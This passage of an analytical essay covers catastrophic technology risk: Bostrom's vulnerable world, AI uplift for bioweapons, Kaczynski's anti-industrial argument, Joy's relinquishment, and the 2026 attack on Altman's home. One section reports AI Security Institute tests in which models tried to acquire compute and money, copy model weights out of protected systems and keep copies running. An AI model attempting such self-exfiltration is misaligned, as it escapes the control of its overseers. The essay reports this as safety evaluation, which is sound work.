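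According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent every serious crime, no authority can make states cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense without being in danger of extinction.

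He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that somebody commits it | Anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | Whichever superpower strikes first survives |
| 2b | A great many people each do a little damage because it pays them | The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
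| 0 | A technology contains a danger that nobody foresaw | A physics experiment converts the planet into a strange form of matter |

Joy's extreme individuals belong to type 1 and Kaczynski's competing powers to types 2a and 2b, so Bostrom's scheme covers both men's fears. Scientists have made the kind of mistake that type 0 involves. In 1954 a new American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in it would not add to the yield.

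The danger in type 1 depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Bostrom imagines a world in which five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same five could make a disease that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of eight billion. He estimates that persuading half of them to reconsider would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because if a weapon is so powerful that one user is enough, 4,000 willing users are about as bad as 8,000.

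### Cameras for everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restricting technological development, changing what people want, building extremely effective policing, and establishing effective global governance. He expects little from the first two, so he examines policing and governance.

To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI programs interpret the pictures and sound in real time. If someone does something suspicious with their hands, a "freedom officer" watches, asks for an explanation and may send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1 percent of the world's output if it cost about $140 a year per person. Every country would have to take part, since any country that refused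 could shelter someone who went on to destroy civilisation.

Governments also could not wait until they saw the danger to build such a system, because making it reliable might take years, while someone could misuse a new discovery within hours or days. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and that even an unused system would make oppression more likely. He suggests designs in which several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could look at the recordings.

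He does not recommend these measures, including the Panopticon. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false, and he says he has not weighed the case against surveillance. But he says the hypothesis gives people a reason to want such powers, and he offers no other general protection against type 1.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that invention is not a blind draw, because engineers develop each technology from earlier ones in steps they can explain. Researchers could therefore map which technologies lead to which, find the black balls in advance and avoid drawing them. He compares this to a good mechanic, who knows which of a car's thousands of parts are likely to fail. This is a fair criticism of the urn analogy, and Bostrom partly concedes it when he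 suggests that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour. But a map of the black balls would be extremely useful to anyone who wanted to draw one. Like Szilard, the mapmakers could not warn people without telling them what to look for.

Ćirković also points out that the number of would-be destroyers can change. He thinks totalitarianism creates many of them, and names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After seeing Red Guards beat her father to death, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the earth. If Ćirković is right, universal surveillance might create some of the would-be destroyers it is meant to catch. However, a fictional character is weak evidence for this effect, and totalitarianism doesn't explain Kaczynski, who grew up in a democracy.

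The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* rejects universal surveillance even if some future technologies would let small groups cause mass destruction. One good reason to reject it is that governments have killed far more people than lone fanatics have. Monitoring every laboratory would protect the world from fanatics, but it would leave the dangerous technology in the hands of officials whom nobody else could watch.

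The hypothesis also doesn't say when the danger will arrive. It could be true even if the first black ball were 10,000 years away, in which case nobody alive today would have reason to wear a surveillance camera. To justify drastic measures now, Bostrom would need to show that the danger is near. He also lists narrower measures that would be worthwhile anyway, such as background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine. These measures wouldn't prevent someone from making a bomb out of glass and batteries, but they address the danger that seems closest.

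### Amodei's use of Joy

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies Joy's argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which was published on 26 January 2026 and discussed in *Fortune* the next day (Kahn 2026). Amodei quotes Joy at length and takes the title of his section on misuse, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's warning about extreme individuals. In a footnote, he says that he read Joy's essay when it came out and that it had a profound impact on him. He found it too pessimistic then and still does, and he rejects Joy's call to give up whole areas of technology, but he thinks the issues it raised were "surprisingly prescient".

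Amodei's quotation omits Joy's statements that knowledge alone would enable people to use the new technologies and that self-replication would hugely amplify the destruction. He may have cut them only to save space, but the first would not have suited his argument. He thinks that making a biological weapon still takes enormous expertise, including practical know-how that nobody can get from a search engine. He considers AI dangerous because it could supply that expertise, guiding an ordinary person through the work for weeks or months much as technical support guides someone with a faulty computer.

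Amodei adds that people who could make a plague today seldom want to, because they usually have long training, promising careers and a lot to lose. People who do want to kill at random seldom have the discipline to learn how. If one person in a million had the motive and one in 100,000 had the skill, and the two were unrelated, a world of eight billion would contain, on average, less than one person with both. The number would be even lower if skilled people were unusually peaceful. If everyone had the skill, 8,000 people would have both.

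There have been exceptions. Amodei mentions Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a member with training in virology who tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. He failed, and the cult instead used nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 14 people. The cult was rich and determined and had an expert, but it still lacked some practical ability, which counts against Joy's claim about knowledge and in favour of Amodei's version. The materials are easier to get now. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

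Amodei also raises an objection that he thinks people rarely make. Violent loners may not want to use disease even if they can. It might infect them, it does not fit the military fantasies that many of them have, and an attack would take months of patient work. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes possible. But he thinks that across millions of people and several years, there is a serious risk of an attack that could kill millions or more. He does not claim that such an attack would end humanity, except perhaps in the remote case of "mirror" organisms, whose molecules would be reversed and which other living things might be unable to break down.

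### What AI does for beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI works as a teacher. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, none of which involved a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

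Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five people without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance when the researchers counted everyone. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

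Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI came to think less of it over the weeks, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. The participants apparently learned some things better by watching someone do them, which supports the comparison with the violin.

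The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline figures. Forecasters expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the researchers had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested, and the researchers say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. On the other hand, they made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, who would have to find a laboratory and materials and join the separate steps.

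Even a modest increase in each plotter's chance of success can matter when many people try. If 100 plotters each had an independent 1 percent chance, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would succeed. Making each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise that to 76 percent. AI might add more to the danger by encouraging people to try who would otherwise have thought it hopeless, and a trial that recruits and pays its participants cannot measure that effect.

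The companies' own tests have worried them more. Amodei reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A doubling falls within Hong and colleagues' range but a tripling does not, although Anthropic may not have measured the same thing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, which its policy requires for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached a similar threshold. Both companies called this a precaution because they could not rule the danger out, so crossing a threshold partly reflects a company's uncertainty. Amodei went further in January 2026, writing that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they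 could guide someone with a science degree in another subject through the whole process.

### AI that copies itself

Joy knew from his work on networks that software can also copy itself. He considered this a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network, and he was more afraid of robots that would build more robots. That view now seems to understate the risk, because hospitals and power stations depend on networks, and an AI that spread through them could do serious harm.

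The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some of the skills this would take. In its *RepliBench* tests of 2025, AI models tried to obtain computing power and money, copy a model's files out of a protected system, set up working copies elsewhere and keep them running. When allowed ten attempts at each task, the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It did well at renting computers and writing simple programs that spread, but badly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving fast. In December 2025 it reported that success on such tests had risen from about 5 percent to 60 percent in two years, though in simplified conditions. The models of late 2026 can probably do more than these results show.

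Unlike Drexler's replicator, an AI of this kind would still need scarce hardware to multiply. A bacterium makes its copies out of whatever it eats. A leading AI model can copy its files in minutes, but each copy needs a set of expensive chips to run on, and only a few companies in the world can make those chips. Even if the files doubled every 1,000 seconds, most of the 69 billion copies would have nowhere to run. Joy thought the new technologies did not require rare materials, but for now this one still does.

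## Ending industrial society as a remedy

Joy and Bostrom wanted to keep modern industry and control its most dangerous products. Kaczynski thought nobody could control modern technology for long, so he called for a worldwide revolution that would bring down the industrial system and leave people to live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters. In his 1995 manifesto he wrote that this revolution might or might not be violent, that it might take decades, and that it would overthrow the economic and technological basis of society, not governments. He offered it then mainly as a way to recover freedom. In 2011 he argued that industrial competition would kill almost everyone, which made the revolution a plan for survival as well.

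### Why Kaczynski rejects reform

Kaczynski regards history as a mixture of unpredictable events and long-term trends. He offers five principles about the trends:

1. A small change to a long-term trend almost always fades, and the trend soon returns to its old course.
2. A change large enough to alter such a trend permanently will alter the whole society.
3. Nobody can predict the consequences of a change that large, unless other societies have already been through the same one.
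4. Nobody can design a new kind of society on paper and expect it to work as planned.
5. People do not consciously and rationally choose the form of their society.

Kaczynski's example of a small change is a campaign against political corruption. The reformers clean up the government, but sooner or later they relax and the corruption creeps back. The American Revolution looks like a counterexample, since the political system it created has lasted, but Kaczynski replies that Britain and its colonies were already moving towards representative democracy. If the founders had lost their nerve, he says, Americans might now have a parliament and a prime minister, but their lives would be much the same.

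He then applies the principles to technology, which he thinks has been reducing freedom since the Industrial Revolution. He argues that a small reform to protect freedom would soon fade. A large one would disrupt society unpredictably, so reformers would be afraid to try it, or would withdraw it once they saw the disruption. Only revolutionaries would accept the risk. He likens compromising with technology to a dispute between two neighbours, in which the stronger one demands some of the other's land, settles for half of what he asked, and keeps coming back for more until he has all of it.

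Kaczynski also thinks that a revolution would attract more devoted supporters than reform would. He argues that few people will devote their lives to restricting genetic engineering, but many have made enormous sacrifices for the promise of a new world. He also believes that people cannot keep the good parts of technology without the bad, and concludes that overthrowing the whole technological system would be easier than permanently restraining any one part of it.

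### How much the principles can support

Kaczynski calls his principles rules of thumb and admits that they have exceptions. Yet he says at the start of the manifesto that no reform can stop the system from depriving people of dignity and autonomy. Rules of thumb cannot justify that certainty. He derives the fifth principle from the first four, and if each of those four held in nine cases out of ten, with unrelated exceptions, all four would hold together only about two times in three. That is a good reason to doubt a particular reform, but it does not justify letting a great many people die on the assumption that every reform will fail.

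His claim that small changes fade is also hard to test, because when a reform does last, he says that the trend was already going that way. He could say, for example, that the abolition of slavery lasted because industry had less use for slaves. Unless he can identify the trend before the reform happens, no reform could count against his claim. The agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which he later acknowledged as a success, is also hard to reconcile with his claim, because governments reversed decades of growth in the use of these chemicals and left the rest of society much as it was.

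The principle about prediction is a bigger problem for him, because the collapse of industry would be a larger change than any reform, so by his own account nobody could predict its results. He admits that nobody can say what would emerge from the "time of troubles" that might follow. He answers that revolutionaries who only want to destroy something do not need a plan for what comes next. The French and Russian revolutionaries destroyed their old societies, even though they failed to create the ones they dreamed of.

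Kaczynski is right that demolishing a house is easier than building one. But people depend on industrial society as a family depends on its house in winter, and anyone who wants to end it ought to know how they will live afterward. He also makes predictions when they suit him, such as that local communities would gain more control over their own affairs. The fall of Rome is a partial precedent, but Rome's rulers had no nuclear weapons to use in desperation.

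He also could not be sure that industry would collapse everywhere. He concedes that the attempt might leave dictators in control of the industrial system, but considers the risk worth taking because he sees little difference between a democratic industrial society and a dictatorial one. The risk should alarm anyone who does see a difference, because if the democracies collapsed and the dictatorships did not, the dangerous competition would continue with fewer restraints.

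### Whether industry would return

Kaczynski argues that people can lose technology, and he distinguishes what a village can make and use unaided from what depends on large organisations. After the fall of Rome, village craftsmen could still build water wheels, but people lost the Roman methods of building roads and let the aqueducts decay. Most technology invented since the Industrial Revolution depends on large organisations. A few craftsmen who wanted to make a refrigerator would first need a generator, a great deal of copper wire and a suitable gas. He thinks that if people lost such technology for a generation or so, they would need centuries to rebuild it.

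People could lose industry, but they might later rebuild it. The survivors would know that electricity and vaccines were possible, and they could take metal from the ruins. But earlier generations have burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so the recovery might be slow.

Kaczynski's theory of competition implies that people would try to rebuild industry, since the first region to produce steel in quantity could arm more soldiers than its neighbours. He writes in one paragraph that many power-hungry people would certainly be anxious to get the factories running again, and in a later one that there is no reason to think anyone would be interested in rebuilding. He may mean that the wish to rebuild would die out after a generation, but any group that later rebuilt would still have the same advantage over its neighbours.

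If industry returned after 500 or 1,000 years, he says, the people living then would have to deal with it. In that case the collapse would only have postponed the danger to human survival, though his answer is reasonable for someone who wants a few centuries of freedom.

### The people who would die

In paragraph 167, Kaczynski admits that many people will die if industrial society breaks down suddenly, because the world can no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He gives no figure. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when industry was only beginning, and more than eight billion are alive now. If farming without machines or manufactured fertiliser could again support about a billion, seven of every eight people would have no food.

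Kaczynski suggests that a gradual breakdown might reduce the population more through fewer births than through more deaths. But even at a decline of 2 percent a year, the population would take about a century to fall from eight billion to one billion, and industry would have to keep feeding people throughout. Kaczynski himself thinks it naive to expect an orderly end to technology.

He gives three reasons for accepting the deaths. One is that revolutionaries might reduce the disaster by hastening it. He argues that they could not bring the system down unless it already had a good chance of breaking down by itself, and that the bigger it grows, the worse its collapse will be. Whether this is right depends on how likely the later collapse is. Suppose that a collapse now would kill seven billion people and that a later one, after the population had grown, would kill nine billion. Causing the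 early collapse would save lives only if the chance of the later one was above 78 percent, so "a good chance" is not enough.

Kaczynski values freedom and dignity above a long life, and thinks it may be better to die fighting than to live a long but purposeless one. People can decide that for themselves, but he would be deciding it for billions of others. He knows most of them would disagree. He advises revolutionaries not to take political power too early, because voters would throw out any party that shrank the economy and took away their luxuries.

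His remaining reason is that the system might cause as much suffering by surviving as by collapsing. Industrial society has shattered many older cultures, and he asks what dictators will do with genetic engineering. But if he cannot tell which future would contain more suffering, he has little reason to choose the one that would soon kill most people.

The collapse of industrial society would kill most of the people it was supposed to save. If only people alive today count, losing seven in eight of them, even to eliminate the risk of extinction, is worthwhile only if that risk is greater than seven in eight. Someone who also cares about future generations might accept that loss at lower odds, since far more people may live in the future than are alive now. But the collapse would then have to make humanity permanently safer, and industry might return. If it never returned, that could itself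 be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

### Moen's criticism

In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (*Bioethics*, 2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen thinks that Kaczynski's conclusion depends on values he never states or defends. Kaczynski admits that people without technology were powerless against disease, but says they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. He considers modern dangers worse because other people impose them. Moen asks why people today could not be stoical too. Who caused a harm matters when assigning blame, but Kaczynski is comparing how well people live. He also worries about power plants failing but not about droughts.

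Kaczynski's best defence is probably that someone who meets a fierce animal can fight it, whereas nobody can do much about an accident at a distant reactor. That fits his belief that people need goals they can reach by their own efforts. But the argument doesn't work for disease. Before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood, and their parents could do almost nothing to save them.

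Kaczynski also says that the freedom to leave society and live in the wild is worthless because society grants it. Moen concludes that, by this standard, no freedom that industrial society allows could count in its favor. Moen slightly overstates when he says that Kaczynski considers only the harms of technology. Kaczynski acknowledges in the manifesto's first paragraph that people in rich countries live longer, though he gives this very little weight.

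Moen also finds Kaczynski inconsistent, because he insists that no society can predict its own behaviour for long, yet is sure that without a collapse humanity faces either extinction or a comfortable captivity like the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. If those were the only alternatives, and avoiding them justified any sacrifice, even a revolution with little hope of success would be worth trying. Moen suspects that this is why such a cynical man could propose so implausible a plan. The revolutionaries would have to shut down industry in every country and then give up the technology that had helped them win.

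Moen shares several of Kaczynski's worries. He agrees that inventors cannot foresee all the effects of their work, just as nobody knew that the printing press would help trigger the Reformation, and that competition pushes groups to use new technologies before anyone can regulate them. Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, another philosopher who defends human enhancement, have the same fears. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Savulescu argued that human beings evolved to live in small tribes and are too aggressive and short-sighted for the weapons they now have. They want to improve people's moral character, by biological means if necessary, whereas Kaczynski wants to return people to the conditions they evolved for. Moen says it is hard to know whether Bostrom's and Savulescu's proposals would work, but he finds them far more promising than Kaczynski's.

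### The argument and the crimes

Between 1978 and 1995 Kaczynski killed three people and wounded 23. His argument can be judged separately from these crimes, which it does not justify. He says himself that revolutionaries cannot break the system unless its own problems have already seriously weakened it, and that small changes to a long-term trend soon fade. By that reasoning, attacking a few scientists and businesspeople could never have stopped technology.

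Kaczynski's crimes brought his manifesto readers, because he threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed it. Moen accepts that this is a reason to hesitate before discussing the manifesto, since the attention might encourage others, but he thinks the worst outcome is for such ideas to be widely known and never carefully criticised. He hopes that criticism will dissuade some of the people they attract.

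Kaczynski had gravely injured Joy's friend Gelernter, and Joy wrote that he was no apologist for him. But he also wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite was not enough to dismiss his argument, and that he felt "compelled to confront it". Joy quoted Kaczynski's warning about dependence on machines but did not adopt his call to destroy industry. Sensationalists still seized on the quotation, as The Register complained at the time.

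In 2023 Pessimists Archive linked Kaczynski to people worried about AI. It said that he amplified "AI doomerism" and that taking his views on AI seriously was dangerous. Readers replied that a deranged person's ravings are negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI, and that people could pause AI without stopping progress in everything else. They were right. The newsletter itself concedes that Kaczynski identified a real problem in pollution, so his believing something doesn't show that it is false.

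People who warn of extinction have to answer the charge that their warnings may lead someone to violence. That could happen even if the warnings were correct.

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan that morning, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Investigators tied the attack to fear of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that federal officials had found an "anti-AI document" in which the suspect wrote of humanity's "impending extinction", and that the district attorney said it could be described as a manifesto. The suspect has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new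 details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, so fear of AI may not be the whole explanation.

Other incidents have a weaker connection with extinction, or none. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a surge of threats against AI companies. One man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees over a supposed theft. Another slipped into the company's lobby and said he needed to warn someone that an executive was going to be killed, but police did not arrest him. Police arrested two people after a second incident at Altman's home, two days after the first, but *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* (Thubron) mentions no motive. Most Americans are pessimistic about AI, but The Philadelphia Inquirer says that they generally worry about more immediate matters such as jobs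 and relationships.

Two years before the attack, the suspect had been active on an online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, though his posts are poor evidence about the forum's other users. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group critical of AI, condemned the violence. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Fortune (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline, a label that people also apply to researchers who want only stricter laws.

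Self-defence requires a clear and imminent threat, no peaceful way to stop it, and force that would actually work. An attack on an AI company's chief executive does not meet these conditions, though someone who believes the company will kill everyone might regard it as self-defence. Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause extinction, and governments can still regulate it. If the executive died, the company would appoint another, and its rivals would carry on. An attack would also make it easier to dismiss everyone who shared the attacker's fears.

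Moen compares Kaczynski's outlook to that of a prisoner in a concentration camp, who should try to escape even if he will probably fail, because everything good is outside. People who say extinction is certain and no law can prevent it encourage this outlook, even if they condemn violence. Bostrom takes the risk of extinction just as seriously but recommends research, stronger institutions and international cooperation, all of which depend on people believing they still have something to lose.

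## Giving up selected technologies as a remedy

Joy wanted to give up much less technology than Kaczynski did. His remedy, relinquishment, would end only the most dangerous work, but by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than banning a weapon, because a ban can still let people study how the weapon would work.

### How Joy arrives at relinquishment

Joy argues by ruling out the alternatives, roughly like this:

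1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics put humanity in danger of extinction.
2. People could flee the earth, build shields against the dangers, or stop developing the technologies.
3. Fleeing would abandon most people, and the dangers would probably follow the rest.
4. Shields would come too late, and developing them would be at least as dangerous as having none.
5. People should therefore stop developing the technologies.

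The escape plan he discusses would use von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. Anyone able to build these would already have the kind of self-copying machine he fears. He also asks who would take responsibility for everyone who stayed behind. This moral objection is serious but has little to do with the survival of the species, which a small colony could secure if the dangers did not follow it. His critics disputed his claims about shields.

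An argument by elimination fails if the list of options is incomplete. Joy leaves out designing the technologies so that they cannot get out of control, licensing the people who use them, and developing protective technologies first. He also holds his options to different standards. He dismisses escape and shields as undesirable, unachievable or both, but calls relinquishment the only realistic alternative without first showing that anyone could achieve it.

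Joy cites the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without asking for anything in return, as evidence that people could give up selected technologies. As Joy explains it, such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so a country that invents one spares its enemies that effort. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972 and one banning chemical weapons in 1993.

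Joy contrasts this with the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos had feared that Hitler would get one first, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. In 1946 the United Nations considered handing atomic work to an international agency, which Joy regards as a form of relinquishment, but it never adopted the plan. By 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concludes that a race is very hard to stop once it has begun, and that people should give up a dangerous technology before anyone has it.

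To verify compliance, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal much more of their work, presumably in exchange for new protection for their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for doing so. Joy admitted that inspection becomes harder the more a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one, and that companies would be developing these technologies for ordinary customers. He also expected people to resist the loss of privacy.

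The biological weapons treaty was an odd model for inspections because it provides for none. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The chemical weapons treaty would have been a better model for Joy to use. Its inspectors have watched governments destroy all their declared stockpiles, the last in 2023.

### Whether the world would agree

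In his reply for the Extropy Institute, More put the chances of global relinquishment at practically zero. Joy had recommended the Dalai Lama's ethics, and More answered that six billion people, many of them desperate for what the technologies could provide, would not read the Dalai Lama and accept Joy's plan. Governments had not even stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

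Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, shares both Joy's alarm and More's doubts. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" if AI continues on its present course. According to NDTV's *Either Greatest Equaliser Or Worst Source Of Injustice*, he would probably support a plan to ease the world into the age of AI but doesn't expect one, because the geopolitical and economic incentives to develop AI at full speed are too strong.

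Joy's best answer is that relinquishment doesn't have to begin with an agreement, since Nixon did not wait for one. Joy also points out that the people developing the new technologies are not fighting a world war, as the builders of the atomic bomb were. More's example is also weaker than it looks, because President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, calls international efforts to restrict these weapons partially effective, but notes that their raw materials were not widely available. Nanotechnology, by contrast, could use carbon, which anyone can get.

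Max More thought that partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those full of hatred and authoritarian ambition. He therefore compared Bill Joy to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. The Foresight Institute raised a similar concern in its guidelines of 2000, warning that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it.

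An imperfect ban could still reduce the risk. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories do dangerous work, and each independently has one chance in 1,000 of releasing something terrible in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is about 63 percent. If 99 percent of the laboratories obey a ban, ten remain. Even if secrecy makes each of those ten laboratories ten times as dangerous as before, the chance falls to about 10 percent. They would also have to work without suppliers, journals or new recruits trained elsewhere, which would slow them down.

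More's objection is much stronger when someone could gain a decisive advantage, because a single cheat might then conquer everyone who had kept the rule. Joy can reply that some weapons do not protect their owners. American anthrax would not have shielded Americans from Soviet anthrax, whereas vaccines might have. This reply works for weapons, but not for research needed to make both the disease and the vaccine.

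Joy's nuclear example also weakens his own position. He says that cutting the world's nuclear weapons to about 100 would remove the threat of extinction from them, so relinquishment can succeed without being complete. But each bomb can explode only once. If the new technologies can copy themselves, as he fears, a single one that escaped the ban might be enough to cause extinction.

### Whether enforcement would need tyranny

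More also believed that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. He recalled how earlier rulers had limited the pursuit of knowledge by burning books, forbidding people to read dangerous ideas and putting science under state control.

Joy concedes that people would lose some freedom. His best answer is that giving individuals the power to destroy civilisation would itself threaten everyone's liberty, an argument he makes in remarks that the Foresight Institute excerpted in 2000.

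How much freedom people would lose under a ban depends on what the authorities have to monitor. Nuclear inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants and leave almost everyone else alone. Enforcing a ban on something that only a large laboratory could make would be similar, but a ban on an idea would require monitoring what people read and say to one another. Joy's talk of limiting knowledge comes uncomfortably close to proposing a ban on ideas.

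But keeping the technologies might require even more surveillance. In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) wanted the police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and noted that intelligence agencies already scanned large numbers of telephone calls for particular words. Bostrom's freedom tags are meant to protect a world that has kept the dangerous inventions. If people gave up a technology while it still needed large facilities, they might not have to watch everyone later.

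### The premise that Kurzweil shares with Kaczynski

Kurzweil's main objection is that the dangerous technologies are also the beneficial ones. Biotechnology could produce a terrible pathogen, but it has already produced human insulin and better treatments for AIDS. He also argues that a government could not simply shut nanotechnology down, because it results from a trend towards smaller components in every industry, driven by countless separate projects with their own purposes.

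To support this, Kurzweil quotes "one observer", who says that people cannot get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good. The observer argues that medical progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on equipment that only a rich, technologically advanced society can supply. Kurzweil then reveals that the observer is Kaczynski. He had used the same trick in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where it disturbed Joy. The passage is paragraph 121 of Kaczynski's manifesto.

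Kurzweil agrees with Kaczynski that the benefits and dangers of technology are deeply entangled. Kaczynski thinks the harm outweighs the good and concludes that the whole technological system must go. Kurzweil thinks the opposite, so he concludes that we must keep the broad fields of technology. If they are right about the entanglement, Joy's attempt to find a middle course is hopeless.

But Kaczynski's example shows only that medicine needs chemistry, not that chemistry needs nerve gas. Governments took lead out of petrol, for example, and people went on driving. Giving up a basic science would be ruinous because so much else depends on it, but giving up one of its many products may do almost no harm. The premise is therefore largely true of whole fields but often false of particular inventions.

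Joy himself distinguishes between uses of genetic engineering. He approves of golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, if its developers take proper care, and says his main concern about genetic engineering is the power to create a plague. He never explains which research people could give up to remove that power without also losing the rice.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could make these judgements in advance. In a reply that the Foresight Institute excerpted, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. If people can't answer that about a machine they have used for a century, they can hardly decide which future inventions to forgo. This is a good objection to giving up robotics, but it doesn't work well against giving up a particular design, because people can know that cars should have brakes without settling whether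 cars have been good for society.

Kaczynski's better argument against selective bans, in paragraph 133, is that social arrangements eventually break down while the technology remains available. A rule with a 95 percent chance of lasting through each decade has about a 60 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about an 8 percent chance of lasting 500 years. A ban that must never fail is extremely hard to keep, much harder than one that only has to last until people find a protection against the technology.

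### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil accepts Kaczynski's premise about whole fields, but he doesn't reject relinquishment altogether. He says he and Joy disagree only about its "granularity", or how large a piece of technology to give up. He proposes fine-grained relinquishment, which means forgoing particular dangerous designs while work in the field continues. Max More also accepted this, as long as it was voluntary and safer methods were available.

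Kurzweil's example of an alternative to Joy's proposal was a rule from the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology. The institute's members had drafted the guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June. By then the institute had invited Joy to a session on the draft, and he had contributed several suggestions. One was to require developers to carry insurance, so that careless ones would pay more.

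The central rule in the Foresight Institute's guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Engineers could make them depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so any machine that escaped would soon stop working. They could also set each machine to shut down on a given date.

Another rule is meant to stop replicators from evolving. A small copying error in an ordinary blueprint may produce a slightly different machine that still works, which natural selection can then favour. The guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any error scrambles all of it and the faulty copy can't build anything.

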